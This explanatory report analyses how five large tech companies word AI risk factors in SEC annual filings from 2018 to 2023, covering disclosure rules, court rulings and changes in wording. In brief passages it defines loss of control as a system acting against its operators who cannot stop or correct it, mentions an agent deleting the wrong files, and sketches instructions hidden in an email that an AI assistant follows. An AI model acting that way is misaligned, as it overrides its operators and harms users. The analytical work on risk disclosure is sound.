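# How Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia describe AI risks to investors

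## What annual reports must say about risk, and how to compare them

US companies listed on a stock exchange must report each year on their business, finances and risks. They file this report, called a 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates US securities markets, and anyone can read it for free. Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia each file one, and all five treat artificial intelligence as a source of both risk and revenue.

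People who study AI safety worry about dangers such as misuse, where a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, and loss of control, where a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Either could in principle lead to catastrophic harm, meaning mass casualties or damage on the scale of a whole society. A 10-K has a narrower purpose than a safety report because it is meant to inform investors about what could make the company's shares lose value. Whether and how a company describes these severe dangers in its 10-K depends partly on what it believes and partly on what securities law requires it to disclose.

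The five companies also play different roles in the AI business. Microsoft builds AI assistants called Copilot into its office software and rents out computing power and AI models through its Azure cloud service, according to its *Form 10-K* (2025). Alphabet, the parent of Google, trains the Gemini models, uses them in Google Search and other products, and sells access to them through Google Cloud. Meta trains its own models and uses AI to run an assistant, rank posts and target advertising on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Amazon rents out computing power and AI models, both its own and other developers', through Amazon Web Services, and designs chips for that service. Nvidia designs the processors on which developers train and run most large AI models, and sells related networking equipment and software. Because Meta would hear about a harmful chatbot answer from its own users, while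 Nvidia would hear about it through its customers' customers, if at all, the two companies are unlikely to describe the same risks.

### The 10-K and the 10-Q

A 10-K is a long document with numbered items in a fixed order. In Microsoft's report for the year to June 30, 2025, filed on July 30, 2025, the description of the business (Item 1) begins on page 3. The risk factors (Item 1A) begin on page 16, the legal proceedings (Item 3) on page 32, the management discussion (Item 7) on page 35 and the financial statements (Item 8) on page 50. The signatures are on page 101.

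Most of what a company says about AI risk appears in two of these parts. Item 1A consists of risk factors, each of which has its own heading and describes something that makes the shares risky to own. In Item 7, managers explain the year's results, the company's spending and the trends they know about.

Between annual reports (10-Ks), companies file a shorter quarterly report, the 10-Q, three times a year. According to a Lexis Practice Advisor guidance note for lawyers, a 10-Q need not repeat the risk factors from the 10-K but must disclose any material change in them. Many 10-Qs therefore contain almost nothing on risk, which investors can read as the company telling them that the annual list still holds.

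Quarterly reports may become optional. On May 5, 2026 the SEC proposed to let companies file one half-yearly report, on a new Form 10-S, in place of the three 10-Qs. According to the National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026), a company would choose by ticking a box on the cover of its 10-K. The half-yearly form would contain the same kinds of disclosure as a 10-Q, including material changes in risk factors, and would be due 40 or 45 days after the half-year ended. For a large company on the calendar year, the first update to its annual risk factors could then come in August, about three months later than now. The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) page still listed the change as a proposal in July 2026, as did *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), a survey by the law firm A&O Shearman, in November. The firm expects final versions of some of the SEC's pending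 rules in early 2027.

### Risk factors under Item 105

The rules for both parts of the 10-K come from Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for everything in a filing apart from the financial statements. Item 105 of the regulation, reproduced in FindLaw's *Item 105 Risk factors* (2025), covers risk factors, which appear in the 10-K under Item 1A. A company must discuss the "material factors" that make an investment in it "speculative or risky", organise them logically, and give each a heading that adequately describes the risk. The rule discourages including risks that could apply to any company, and any that are included must go at the end under the caption "General Risk Factors". The discussion must be in plain English, and if it is longer than 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages near the front of the report.

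Item 105 also directs the company to explain concisely how each risk affects the company or its securities. When the five companies describe AI risks, they must therefore cover company exposure, which is loss to the company itself through lower sales, higher costs, lawsuits, regulation or a damaged reputation. The instruction does not extend to third-party harm, which is injury to users, other organisations or society, whether or not the company ever pays for it. Risk factors often mention third-party harm, but usually as a cause of company exposure. For example, the AI injures someone, the injured person sues, and the company loses money.

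How long and how general should all this be? Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, was a commissioner in 2005 when the agency extended risk factors from share prospectuses to annual reports. Atkins (2026), in *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, recalled that he and his colleagues had expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night". Risk factors instead became one of the longest sections of the average 10-K. The SEC tried to shorten them in the SEC's *Modernization of Regulation S–K Items 101, 103, and 105* (2020), which introduced the 15-page threshold. As the National Law Review reported, the agency wanted companies to concentrate on risks that reasonable investors would find important, and it predicted fewer generic warnings and perhaps shorter sections. Atkins says that many companies kept their long lists and put a summary on top, and that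 at many large companies the section grew. (Microsoft's runs from page 16 to page 30 in fiscal 2025, which puts it right around the threshold.)

Risk sections are probably long because warnings help companies defend themselves in court. Atkins points to two legal defences, the "bespeaks caution" doctrine and a statutory safe harbour for forecasts. Under either, a company can answer a shareholder's fraud claim by showing that it accompanied an optimistic statement with meaningful warnings. A lawyer drafting Item 1A therefore has good reason to add a risk and little reason to remove one. This makes a phrase about AI weaker evidence than it looks, since it may reflect a real worry among managers or may be there to protect against a lawsuit, and readers can rarely tell which from the wording alone.

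What companies must disclose under Item 105 depends on the meaning of "material". A fact is material if a reasonable investor would be likely to consider it important in deciding whether to buy or sell. Courts also say that an omitted fact is material if disclosing it would have significantly changed the "total mix" of information available to that investor.

Neither version of the test measures how badly the public suffers. Investors outside the company held Microsoft shares worth $3.1 trillion at the end of 2024. An AI failure could ruin several people's lives and still be too small financially to change investors' view of a company that size, unless it led to regulatory action, large lawsuits or a loss of customers. An AI catastrophe, however, would almost certainly matter to shareholders, so a company that leaves this risk out of its report must be assuming that it is too unlikely, too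 remote from its own business, or already covered by broader wording.

### Known trends and uncertainties under Item 303

Item 303 governs the management discussion. Deloitte's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* describes the usual contents: an overview of the business, a comparison of results between periods, cash and borrowing, and the accounting estimates that require the most judgement. Companies must also disclose any trend, event or uncertainty known to managers that is reasonably likely to affect the company's finances materially. The SEC's *Management's Discussion and Analysis, Selected Financial Data, and Supplementary Financial Information* (2021) gave the rule its present structure and added a statement of its objective at the start. According to BCLP's *SEC Simplifies MD&A and Related Financial Disclosure Requirements*, part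 of that objective is to disclose what managers know that would make the reported figures a poor guide to the future.

The management discussion starts from what managers already know, whereas a risk factor can describe something that nobody at the company has ever seen happen. *SEC Updates MD&A and Other Financial Disclosure Requirements*, a law-firm memo, explains what managers should do when they know of an uncertainty but cannot say how likely it is to turn out badly. They should assume the bad outcome occurs and ask whether it would be reasonably likely to have a material effect. If it would, and a reasonable investor would think that leaving it out significantly changed the information available, the company must disclose it. The memo applies the same reasoning to a known uncertainty when managers can judge the likelihood of a bad outcome and do not consider it remote.

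A contract to lease data centres easily passes the Item 303 test, and the 2021 rule specifically requires companies to disclose material cash requirements from known contractual obligations. An AI accident that nobody foresees fails the test because it is not "known". Two honest management teams could disagree about a weakness that engineers have found in a system already on sale, if nobody can yet estimate the consequences. Item 303 makes AI spending much easier to see than AI accidents, so a management discussion that covers the spending at length but omits accidents is not proof that managers think accidents are unimportant.

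### When "may" misleads

Companies mostly write risk factors in the conditional, saying that an attack "may" occur or a product "could" fail. This wording is accurate before the event happens but can give a false impression afterward, because readers who are told that something could happen will naturally assume that it has not.

Alphabet became the leading example. Mondaq's *Derisking Your Risk Disclosures* recounts that the company filed its 10-K for 2017, which included a section of risk factors, in February 2018. Shareholders later alleged that the company then discovered a security problem in Google's social network, Google+. According to Justia's *Rhode Island v. Alphabet, Inc* (2021), they complained that Google and Alphabet concealed the discovery, made only generic statements about cybersecurity risk, and told investors that the risk factors had not materially changed. *Hypothetical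 Risk Factors* (2021), a commentary for corporate lawyers, stresses that the risk was hypothetical when the 10-K appeared but real by the time the later 10-Qs reaffirmed the old wording.

A district court dismissed the shareholders' case against Alphabet, but a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, revived part of it on June 16, 2021, in *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation*. According to Cooley PubCo's *Hypothetical risk factors misleading* (2021), the panel reasoned that the shareholders had plausibly alleged that Alphabet misled investors by presenting as hypothetical a risk that had already come about. The judges were deciding whether the case could go forward, so they did not find that Alphabet had committed fraud.

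Alphabet asked the Supreme Court to settle whether risk factors must disclose only future risks or also whether a risk "has come to fruition in the past". The Ninth Circuit's ruling concerned a known event that investors would have wanted to hear about. The narrower reading has some merit, since a risk section is about the future and adding a history to every warning would make Item 1A even longer, but these points are stronger against a duty to list every past incident than against that ruling. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2022, and the Ninth Circuit followed its own ruling in 2023 in a suit against Facebook, now Meta, over the Cambridge Analytica scandal. All five companies are headquartered in California or Washington state, within the Ninth Circuit's territory.

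The ruling also changed lawyers' advice. Mondaq suggested that companies add a disclaimer saying that when they describe a risk, they are not claiming it hasn't already materialised. If a company adds one, readers can infer even less than before from the word "may" about whether a risk has materialised.

### The filing calendar

The five companies do not share a fiscal year. Microsoft's ends on June 30, Nvidia's ends on the last Sunday in January, and the other three use the calendar year. The same label can also refer to different periods, as fiscal 2023 ended in June 2023 for Microsoft but in January 2023 for Nvidia. Grouping the fiscal years into a common "reporting year" avoids this problem. Reporting year 2025, for example, includes Microsoft's year ending in June 2025, calendar 2025 for Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, and Nvidia's fiscal 2026, which ended in January 2026. The table gives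 the date each company filed its 10-K.

| Reporting year | Microsoft | Alphabet | Meta | Amazon | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | July 28, 2022 (fiscal 2022) | February 3, 2023 | February 2, 2023 | February 3, 2023 | February 24, 2023 (fiscal 2023) |
| 2023 | July 27, 2023 (fiscal 2023) | January 31, 2024 | February 2, 2024 | February 2, 2024 | February 21, 2024 (fiscal 2024) |
| 2024 | July 30, 2024 (fiscal 2024) | February 5, 2025 | January 30, 2025 | February 7, 2025 | February 26, 2025 (fiscal 2025) |
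| 2025 | July 30, 2025 (fiscal 2025) | February 2026 | January 2026 | February 2026 | February 2026 (fiscal 2026) |
| 2026 | July 2026 (fiscal 2026) | Due early 2027 | Due early 2027 | Due early 2027 | Due early 2027 (fiscal 2027) |

In every row, Microsoft's report is the earliest, by six or seven months. Its report for 2022 came out four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the other four companies filed theirs a few months after the release. If a subject is missing from Microsoft's report but present in Nvidia's for the same reporting year, the filing dates alone may explain the difference, even if the two companies' attitudes were the same.

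### Four questions for every passage

Companies use the word "harm" for everything from an embarrassing chatbot answer to injury across a whole society, so counting the word would not tell us much. To compare passages across companies and years, we can ask whether the harm falls on the company or on someone outside it, how severe it is, what causes it, and whether the company describes it as something that could happen or something that already has.

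A risk factor about AI can refer to three different causes of harm. The first is flawed output, such as a false statement or a biased recommendation, that somebody relies on. The second is misuse, in which the system does what its user wants and the user wants to do harm. The third is the system's own actions. Harm of this kind has become more likely with agentic AI, meaning systems that run code, use websites or take other steps with little human direction. Loss of control is the severe end of this third category. An agent that deletes the wrong files has acted on its own, but its operators haven't lost control of it in the serious sense if they can still stop it.

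A sentence from Microsoft's fiscal 2025 report, filed on July 30, 2025, shows how the questions work. It appears in the risk factor on AI, just before the operational risks in *Risk Factors*. Microsoft writes that poor practices in developing or deploying AI "could" lead to incidents that make people less willing to accept AI, "cause harm to individuals, customers, or society", or leave its products and services not working as intended.

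Microsoft is unusually clear about who would suffer. It names individuals, customers and society, which are all third parties, and does not immediately describe the harm to them as a legal cost to itself. But the same sentence lists commercial effects before and after this harm, and the risk factor's heading warns of "reputational or competitive harm or liability". The passage as a whole is still about the company's exposure, as Item 105 requires.

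The sentence is least specific about severity. "Society" suggests that many people could be affected, but not how badly. Large amounts of mediocre AI-written text might harm society a little, while a system that helped someone make a weapon might harm it enormously. The wording covers both cases without specifying either, so it would be wrong to count it as a warning of catastrophic harm, and nearly as wrong to say that Microsoft had ruled such harm out.

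Microsoft attributes AI problems to "ineffective or inadequate" practices, its own or other companies'. Careless development best explains flawed output, though it could equally leave a system open to misuse or let an agent act in ways nobody wanted. The terms "misuse", "catastrophic" and "control" do not appear in this AI risk factor, but a later sentence mentions "unintended usage or customization by our customers and partners", which partly overlaps with misuse without suggesting that anyone means harm. A word search can therefore miss a danger that a filing describes in other words. Anyone who claims that a filing omits a danger should state which terms they searched for and in which part of the document, and should also read the text for other descriptions of that danger.

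Microsoft uses the verb "could", which presents the incidents as possible. Since the Alphabet decision, the company has had a strong reason not to write "could" about a material incident that it knows has already happened. But the sentence would still be truthful if Microsoft had dealt with any number of smaller incidents by July 2025, as long as none was important enough to change an investor's mind.

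## Reports on 2022: the wording in place before generative AI products spread

Microsoft and Alphabet were warning investors about AI before chatbots became mainstream products. Their 2022 reports still used language they had first written in 2018 or early 2019. Microsoft's 10-K, filed on July 28, 2022, had a separate risk factor for AI, while Alphabet's, filed on February 3, 2023, covered AI in a couple of sentences within a risk factor about new investments.

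The baseline below covers only the Microsoft and Alphabet reports. These are not evidence of how Meta, Amazon or Nvidia worded their reports for 2022, because the companies play such different roles in the AI business.

### How Microsoft's AI risk factor began

In its 10-K for fiscal 2017, Microsoft presented AI as a selling point. It described a strategy of building platforms for an "intelligent cloud and an intelligent edge infused with AI" in a risk factor about the cost and competition of moving to online services. Between the passage on platform competition and the end of Item 1A, there was no risk factor on AI.

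Microsoft's wording on AI risk dates from its annual report for the year to June 2018, and the company probably settled on it in the three months or so before filing. The change is fairly easy to date because Microsoft repeated its risk factors at length in its quarterly reports at the time, although the rules did not require it to. In the 10-Q that Microsoft signed on April 26, 2018, neither "AI" nor "artificial intelligence" appears in the part of Item 1A that runs from personal data to the end. The annual report came out on August 3, according to Quartz's *Microsoft warned investors that biased or flawed AI could hurt the company's image*. By then Microsoft had added a risk factor on AI and, in its passage on regulation, a warning that lawmakers or regulators might act on AI, "increasing costs or restricting opportunity".

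According to the heading of the new risk factor, problems with AI in Microsoft's products "may result in reputational harm or liability". The text below it describes two quite different ways this could happen.

One risk Microsoft describes is that its AI could be defective. Algorithms "may be flawed", and datasets "may be insufficient or contain biased information". Such defects could undermine "the decisions, predictions, or analysis" that AI applications produce, and Microsoft could then lose ground to competitors, face legal liability or suffer damage to its brand. This wording fits the AI that companies were selling in 2018, which mostly sorted, scored and predicted things, and the danger was that a customer would rely on a wrong answer.

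Microsoft also warned that it might offer AI that people found controversial because of its impact on "human rights, privacy, employment, or other social issues". Even without a defect, the company could lose customers if a police force used its accurate face recognition system against protesters, or if its software did a clerk's job well enough to replace the clerk. This risk doesn't fit neatly under flawed output, misuse or a system's own actions, because some people may object even when the product works and the buyer acts legally.

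In both cases, Microsoft described losses to itself. The word "harm" appears several times in the 2018 risk factor, always meaning competitive, brand or reputational harm. People outside the company appear only indirectly, as people whose rights, privacy or jobs might be affected and whose objections might then hurt Microsoft.

### How the press read it

Quartz seems to have noticed the passage first, and connected it to an embarrassing finding about Microsoft's facial recognition software. In February 2018 Joy Buolamwini, a graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, had shown that the software was less accurate for women and for people of colour. Microsoft updated it and published a blog post about bias, in which its researcher Hanna Wallach explained that systems trained on data from a biased society will reproduce its biases. In March the company set up an internal group on AI and ethics,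 called AETHER.

The order of events makes the connection plausible, and Microsoft's phrase about datasets that "contain biased information" closely matches Wallach's explanation. But the evidence is weak. Microsoft did not mention facial recognition in the risk factor, and it did not answer the trade publication CRN's request for comment before *Microsoft Warns That Artificial Intelligence, Trade Policies May Present Risks To Business* went to press. Microsoft also wrote in the same passage that it was building AI into many of its products and expected that part of the business to grow, and its lawyers may simply have wanted a warning to accompany that statement.

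CRN called this the first time Microsoft had mentioned AI "in such detail" among its risk factors, which is consistent with the earlier filings. Other outlets were less precise. Business Insider's *Microsoft warns investors that its artificial intelligence tech could go awry* described a technology that might misbehave and damage the company's reputation. Quartz's headline, about harm to the company's image, was closer to Microsoft's wording. "Go awry" suggests a machine doing something nobody intended, whereas Microsoft's examples were bad data, flawed algorithms and public controversy.

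### What Microsoft had changed by July 2022

Microsoft's 10-K for fiscal 2022 kept the basic structure of the 2018 risk factor and repeated some of its sentences word for word. The table shows the two versions side by side.

| | Fiscal 2018, filed August 3, 2018 | Fiscal 2022, filed July 28, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Activity in the heading | "Use" of AI in Microsoft's offerings | "Development and use" of AI |
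| Whose AI | Microsoft's own products | Also "first- and third-party AI" that customers build into their own systems |
| Defects | Flawed algorithms; insufficient or biased data | The same words |
| Bad practice | "Inappropriate or controversial data practices" | "Ineffective or inadequate AI development or deployment practices" |
| Result of bad practice | People become less willing to accept AI | The same, or incidents that "cause harm to individuals or society" |
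| Legal exposure | Legal liability | Regulatory action, and liability under proposed laws such as the EU's |
| Sources of controversy | Human rights, privacy, employment, other social issues | The same, plus economic and political issues |

The most important change is the mention of harm to "individuals or society". In 2018 Microsoft had written only about harm to itself, but its 2022 report, published before ChatGPT came out, also covered harm to others. The fiscal 2025 report uses nearly the same sentence but adds "customers" to the list of those who might be hurt.

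The other edits mostly widen the range of things that could go wrong. In 2018 Microsoft warned that the defects could undermine "decisions, predictions, or analysis", which implies a system that gives advice. By 2022 it had replaced that phrase with "these deficiencies and other failures of AI systems", which is broad enough to also cover a system that acts. I think this is weak evidence of foresight, because broad wording is also safer in court.

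In 2018 Microsoft wrote that regulatory action on AI "could also emerge", and by 2022 it wrote that such action "is emerging". The EU had proposed its AI law in the meantime, so the old wording would have been out of date.

### AI in the rest of Microsoft's risk section

A danger from AI could also appear outside a risk factor on AI. Microsoft's fiscal 2022 Item 1A mentions AI in four places between page 24 and the section's end on page 36. These are the AI risk factor on page 29, the cloud strategy, the line on regulation, and a risk factor on the internet of things, meaning networks of connected devices and sensors.

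The last of these refers most plainly to physical danger. Microsoft wrote that uses of such devices "may increasingly affect personal health and safety", and listed AI among the computing capabilities the devices rely on. It was already making this point in 2018. But the hazard is a defective product, such as a medical sensor that fails, and AI is one component among many.

Several words that AI safety researchers would look for appear in these pages with other meanings. "Misuse" refers to personal data and intellectual property. "Catastrophic" refers to earthquakes, extreme weather, cyberattacks, terrorism and pandemics that might interrupt Microsoft's operations. "Control" appears in discussions of export controls, security controls and device components that Microsoft does not make. The word "autonomous" does not appear.

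Microsoft warned that users might turn its platforms to "objectionable or illegal ends", naming GitHub, LinkedIn, Bing and Xbox among others. It also warned that both its consumer and its enterprise services might spread harmful or illegal content. Microsoft was mostly concerned with impersonation, manipulation and bad content, and it did not connect these warnings to AI. They could still be read as covering the misuse of AI, since a customer who generated fraudulent messages with an AI model on Azure would be using an enterprise service illegally. Microsoft also did not mention AI in its long risk factor on cyberattacks (pages 26 to 28), where an investor might have expected to read about attackers using AI to find weaknesses or write malicious software.

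In 2018 Microsoft put its AI risk factor near the end of an undivided list. The 2022 report places it in a group with cybersecurity, data privacy and platform abuse, which suggests that Microsoft saw AI as a source of harm its products might cause. Alphabet instead grouped AI with investments that might not pay off.

### Alphabet's sentence

Alphabet gave its first warning about six months after Microsoft, in its 10-K for 2018, filed in February 2019. In a risk factor on competition, Alphabet (2018) wrote that new products, including those using AI and machine learning, could raise "ethical, technological, legal, and other challenges". It said these might damage its brands, reduce demand and lower its revenue.

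Wired reported in *Google and Microsoft Warn That AI May Do Dumb Things* that this was the first time the warning had appeared in Alphabet's risk factors. It also contrasted the warning with what management had said a day earlier, when Alphabet announced quarterly revenue of $39.3 billion, up 22 percent on the year before. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave part of the credit to machine learning that matched advertisements more closely to what consumers wanted, but he did not mention ethical or legal trouble from the same technology. An investor who followed only the announcement would not have heard about these risks, though the omission was not improper, since companies use results announcements to explain their results and Item 1A to list their risks.

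InsideHook also repeated Wired's point that Alphabet presented itself as a leader in AI research but had warned investors later than Microsoft. The six-month delay is a weak basis for criticism, because the companies' different fiscal years could account for all of it.

Over the next four years Alphabet edited the sentence lightly and moved it. Alphabet (2021) placed it among the risks of new ventures and added "regulatory" to the list of challenges. In 2018 Alphabet wrote that AI products "can raise" these challenges, and in 2021 that they "raise" them. The new wording presents the challenges as a fact and only the damage to Alphabet's business as a possibility. This is more candid, though an editor may only have been shortening the sentence.

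In its 10-K for 2022, Alphabet added that AI products "require significant investment". The sentence is on page 11, at the end of a risk factor about investments that might distract managers or fail to earn an adequate return. Earlier in the same risk factor, Alphabet gives AI as an example of what it was spending money on.

An investor could learn very little from this wording about how AI might cause harm. Microsoft did explain that biased data could lead to a bad decision and then to a lawsuit. But Alphabet named categories of trouble without giving examples, so a reader couldn't tell whether an "ethical" challenge was minor or grave.

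Alphabet filed its 2022 report in February 2023, a little over two months after the release of ChatGPT. In the risk factor on competition, on page 10, the company warned that "competitors and new entrants" might offer experiences as good as its own or better, and that new technologies could "reduce usage of our products and services". Neither phrase is in the corresponding risk factor in the 2018 report. The 2022 risk factor does not mention AI, though many readers at the time would have thought of chatbots replacing web searches.

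Alphabet was also vaguer than Microsoft about regulation. On page 9, in its description of the business, it listed the subjects on which governments had been passing new laws, including privacy, content moderation, competition and climate change. The list did not include AI, although Microsoft had told its investors six months earlier that AI legislation was emerging.

### The 2022 baseline by type of harm

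The last table records which harms each company connected with AI. The Microsoft entries come from the AI risk factor on page 29, and the Alphabet entries from the risk factor on new investments on pages 10 and 11. Neither passage contains the words "misuse", "autonomous", "control" or "catastrophic". The table quotes broader wording where it might cover a danger.

| | Microsoft, fiscal 2022 (filed July 28, 2022) | Alphabet, 2022 (filed February 3, 2023) |
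|---|---|---|
| Form of the warning | A risk factor of its own | Sentences inside another risk factor |
| Flawed output | Named: flawed algorithms, insufficient or biased data | Not named; "technological" challenges could include it |
| Misuse | Not named; Microsoft warned separately about abuse of its platforms | Not named; "ethical" or "legal" challenges could include it |
| Autonomous action | Not named; "other failures of AI systems" could include it | Not named; "technological" challenges could include it |
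| Loss of control | Not named; only the same general phrase could include it | Not named; only the same general word could include it |
| Catastrophic harm | Not named; harm to "society" has no stated limit | Not named; no statement about how severe the harm could be |

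## Reports on 2023: AI gets risk factors of its own

In its report for 2023, Alphabet gave AI a risk factor with its own heading, as Microsoft had done since 2018. Meta also had one. Microsoft filed first, on July 27, 2023, and rewrote its existing risk factor to cover generative AI, systems that produce text, images or code. Alphabet filed on January 31, 2024, and Meta two days later. Meta went furthest in warning about misuse, telling investors that outsiders might use its models for cyberattacks or in ways that threaten people's safety.

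The year-on-year comparison covers Microsoft and Alphabet, while Meta's wording is given as of February 2024. None of these three reports shows how Amazon or Nvidia worded their own risk factors. Nvidia is discussed only in connection with the US export rules of October 2023.

### Microsoft adds generative AI and OpenAI

Microsoft kept the outline of its AI risk factor, on page 29, but changed the examples. The 2022 version warned of flawed algorithms and insufficient or biased data. Microsoft now added that training methods might be flawed, that datasets might be "overbroad", and that AI-generated content might be "offensive, illegal, or otherwise harmful". It did not explain "overbroad", which probably refers to training data containing material that the developer had no right to use or did not want.

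The sentence about generated content matters most. A system that scores loan applications does damage when somebody trusts a wrong score, but a system that writes can also do damage with text that nobody relies on, such as an insult or a copied chapter of a book. After the sentence on generated content, Microsoft added that "human review of certain outputs may be required", but did not say which outputs or who would review them.

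In 2022 the company had written about harm to individuals or society. In 2023 it also mentioned harm to customers and, in the same sentence, the possibility that its products and services would not work as intended.

In its 2022 report, Microsoft attributed its legal and competitive exposure to "these deficiencies and other failures of AI systems". In 2023 it changed this to the milder "these and other challenges associated with innovative technologies". The old wording was the closest Microsoft had come to covering a system that does something harmful on its own. But the reference to products "not working as intended" covers some of the same risks, so the change is probably more in tone than in substance.

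Microsoft had previously cited proposed AI legislation in places such as the EU as a legal risk. It now added "new applications of existing data protection, privacy, intellectual property, and other laws". This risk doesn't depend on new legislation, since a court could decide that existing copyright law already forbids some of what an AI developer does. On page 32, Microsoft also named the EU's AI Act, then still under consideration, and warned that it might raise costs or reduce opportunities for its AI services in Europe.

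In its AI risk factor, Microsoft says that the AI in its products may come from itself or from others, "including our strategic partner, OpenAI". The same factor covers inadequate practices "by Microsoft or others". Together, these statements imply that OpenAI's mistakes could hurt Microsoft.

The other mention of OpenAI is in a risk factor on page 25 about acquisitions, joint ventures and alliances. Microsoft lists the third phase of its OpenAI partnership, announced in January 2023, after its purchases of ZeniMax for $8.1 billion and Nuance for $18.8 billion and its agreement to buy the games company Activision Blizzard for $68.7 billion. It gives no figure for the OpenAI deal. The risks it describes are common to any acquisition or partnership: a poor return, distracted managers, or an arrangement that doesn't allow for a party's changing interests and ends in "early termination or renegotiation".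 Neither passage discusses how OpenAI tests its models, or what Microsoft could do if it considered one of them unsafe to sell.

### AI in the rest of Microsoft's risk section

Microsoft's 2022 report mentioned AI in four places between the passage on cloud strategy and the end of Item 1A. The 2023 report mentioned it in at least ten, between pages 24 and 33. Some of the additions describe purely commercial risks. Microsoft says that users may not engage with features such as Bing Chat, and that its AI services might face lawsuits. In the risk factor on outages, it says that adding AI to existing services increases the demands on its data centres, which depend on land, energy and servers, including the graphics processors that run AI models.

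In 2022, Microsoft did not mention AI in its long risk factor on cyberattacks. In 2023, it wrote that its growing internal use of generative AI "may create new attack methods for adversaries". It added that the field was new, that people were still learning how to protect such systems, and that features relying on generative AI might face unanticipated threats.

In both warnings, AI is a weak point through which someone might attack Microsoft or its customers. An attacker could, for example, hide instructions in an email that an AI assistant will read and follow. Neither warning covers attackers who use AI to write malicious software or find flaws. Microsoft describes hackers' methods in some detail on page 26, including malicious software and tricking employees into giving up passwords, but does not mention AI there.

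Microsoft does describe one deliberate, though minor, misuse of AI. On page 28, in the risk factor on platform abuse, it says that users might impersonate other people or organisations, "including through the use of AI technologies". In 2022 Microsoft had warned of impersonation without connecting it to AI. The new clause covers any AI, not just Microsoft's.

If anything, the reports on 2023 linked AI to physical danger less closely than before. Microsoft repeated its 2022 warning about connected devices and personal safety, but that risk factor no longer mentions AI. The list of computing capabilities that includes AI appears five pages earlier, in the passage on cloud strategy.

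### Alphabet's headed factor

Alphabet's AI risk factor is on page 16 of its report for 2023, under a heading that warns of damage to its reputation and greater exposure to liability. In the previous year's report, Alphabet (2023) warned about AI in the factor on new investments, and the risks on pages 9 to 13 included no AI factor with its own heading. The heading therefore appears to be new in the 2023 report, unless Alphabet had already used it in a quarterly update.

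Alphabet kept its old warning when it added the new factor. On page 12 it still says that new products, including those using AI, "raise ethical, technological, legal, regulatory, and other challenges". It cut only the statement that such products require significant investment, and it makes that point a page earlier, in a new paragraph on AI in the competition factor.

In its 2022 report, Alphabet warned about new competitors without mentioning AI in that risk factor. In its 2023 report, it says that rivals may develop AI that is as good as its own, better, or cheaper to run, and that they may hold patents that prevent Alphabet from selling its own AI products. It also says it may depend on other companies' equipment, at prices it does not set.

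The risk factor with its own heading comes immediately before the one on data privacy and security. Microsoft puts its AI risk factor in a similar place, and the two factors are alike in other ways too.

| Subject | Microsoft, filed July 27, 2023 | Alphabet, filed January 31, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening of the heading | "Issues in the development and use of AI" | The same words |
| Source of legal exposure | "these and other challenges associated with innovative technologies" | The same words |
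| Ethics | "Some AI scenarios present ethical issues" | "Some uses of AI will present ethical issues" |
| Side effects | "unintended consequences, unintended usage or customization" | "Unintended consequences, uses, or customization" |
| Social effects | Human rights, privacy, employment, and other social, economic or political issues | Human rights, privacy, employment, or other social concerns |
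| Security of AI features (in a separate factor) | "susceptible to unanticipated security threats" | The same words |

Alphabet's lawyers probably took the shared phrases from Microsoft's report, which had been public for six months, or from a common template. The shared phrases are therefore weak evidence of what people at Google were worried about in early 2024, and the passages where Alphabet departed from that source are better evidence.

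Alphabet begins with a list of risks: harmful content, inaccuracies, discrimination, infringement of intellectual property, defamation, data privacy and cybersecurity. Several of these can injure people outside the company, but Alphabet names them without describing anyone getting hurt, and it leaves out Microsoft's sentence about incidents that could harm individuals, customers or society.

Alphabet also added that it has devoted significant resources to developing AI responsibly, but may not identify or resolve all "AI-related issues, deficiencies, and/or failures before they arise". The first part is reassuring and perhaps partly promotional. The second is more useful to an investor because it means Alphabet expects that some faults could get past its tests and reach users. Microsoft's risk factor has no equivalent statement.

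Alphabet mentions misuse of AI in only one sentence, on page 18, where it writes that greater use of AI in its products and internal systems "may create new avenues of abuse for bad actors". The surrounding risk factor is about spam, fake advertising traffic and websites that manipulate search rankings, so Alphabet presumably had mainly these abuses in mind, though the wording isn't limited to them.

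The discussion of regulation grew the most. In 2023, Alphabet added AI to its list of subjects attracting new laws. It also describes the December 2023 provisional agreement on the EU's AI Act, including requirements for general-purpose AI models, and the White House's executive order on "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" AI. Alphabet says the order sets up a framework for regulating the development of certain foundation models, the large models on which other products are built. Governments were responding to dangers they believed these models posed, but Alphabet doesn't mention those dangers in that passage and cites the order only as an example of rules that could lead to penalties.

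### Meta's list of harms

Meta described AI as an investment that might fail. The risk factor on page 22 of its *Annual Report 2023* is headed "We may not be successful in our artificial intelligence initiatives" and begins with Meta's spending on infrastructure and staff. The 2023 report alone does not show whether Meta had used the same wording a year earlier. AI came first among the six investment priorities Meta listed for 2024, but the two-page summary at the start of its risk factors does not contain the words "AI" or "artificial intelligence".

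In the factor itself, Meta says there are "significant risks involved in developing and deploying AI" and lists those its work on generative AI brings:

- harmful or illegal content
- inaccuracy
- misinformation, including about elections
- bias, discrimination and toxicity
- infringement of intellectual property
- defamation
- data privacy
- cybersecurity
- sanctions and export controls

About half the risks on the list could also apply to users' posts on social media. But with generative AI, Meta's own software writes the content. US law, mainly Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, has long given online services some protection from liability for what their users publish. Meta says it is uncertain how laws on online services and "intermediary liability" will apply to AI-generated content. If a court held that a chatbot's answer is Meta's own speech, Meta could face a defamation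 claim that it would have avoided if a user had written the same words.

Later in the paragraph, Meta adds a second list, which mixes regulation, lawsuits, ethical concerns and consumers' dislike of automation with "activities that threaten people's safety or well-being on- or offline". This is the only item in either list that clearly includes physical injury. The wording is stock language, and Alphabet uses almost the same phrase twice in its 2023 report, both times about abuse of its platforms, not AI. Meta seems to have applied a warning written for social networks to AI, rather than taken a fresh look at what advanced models can do.

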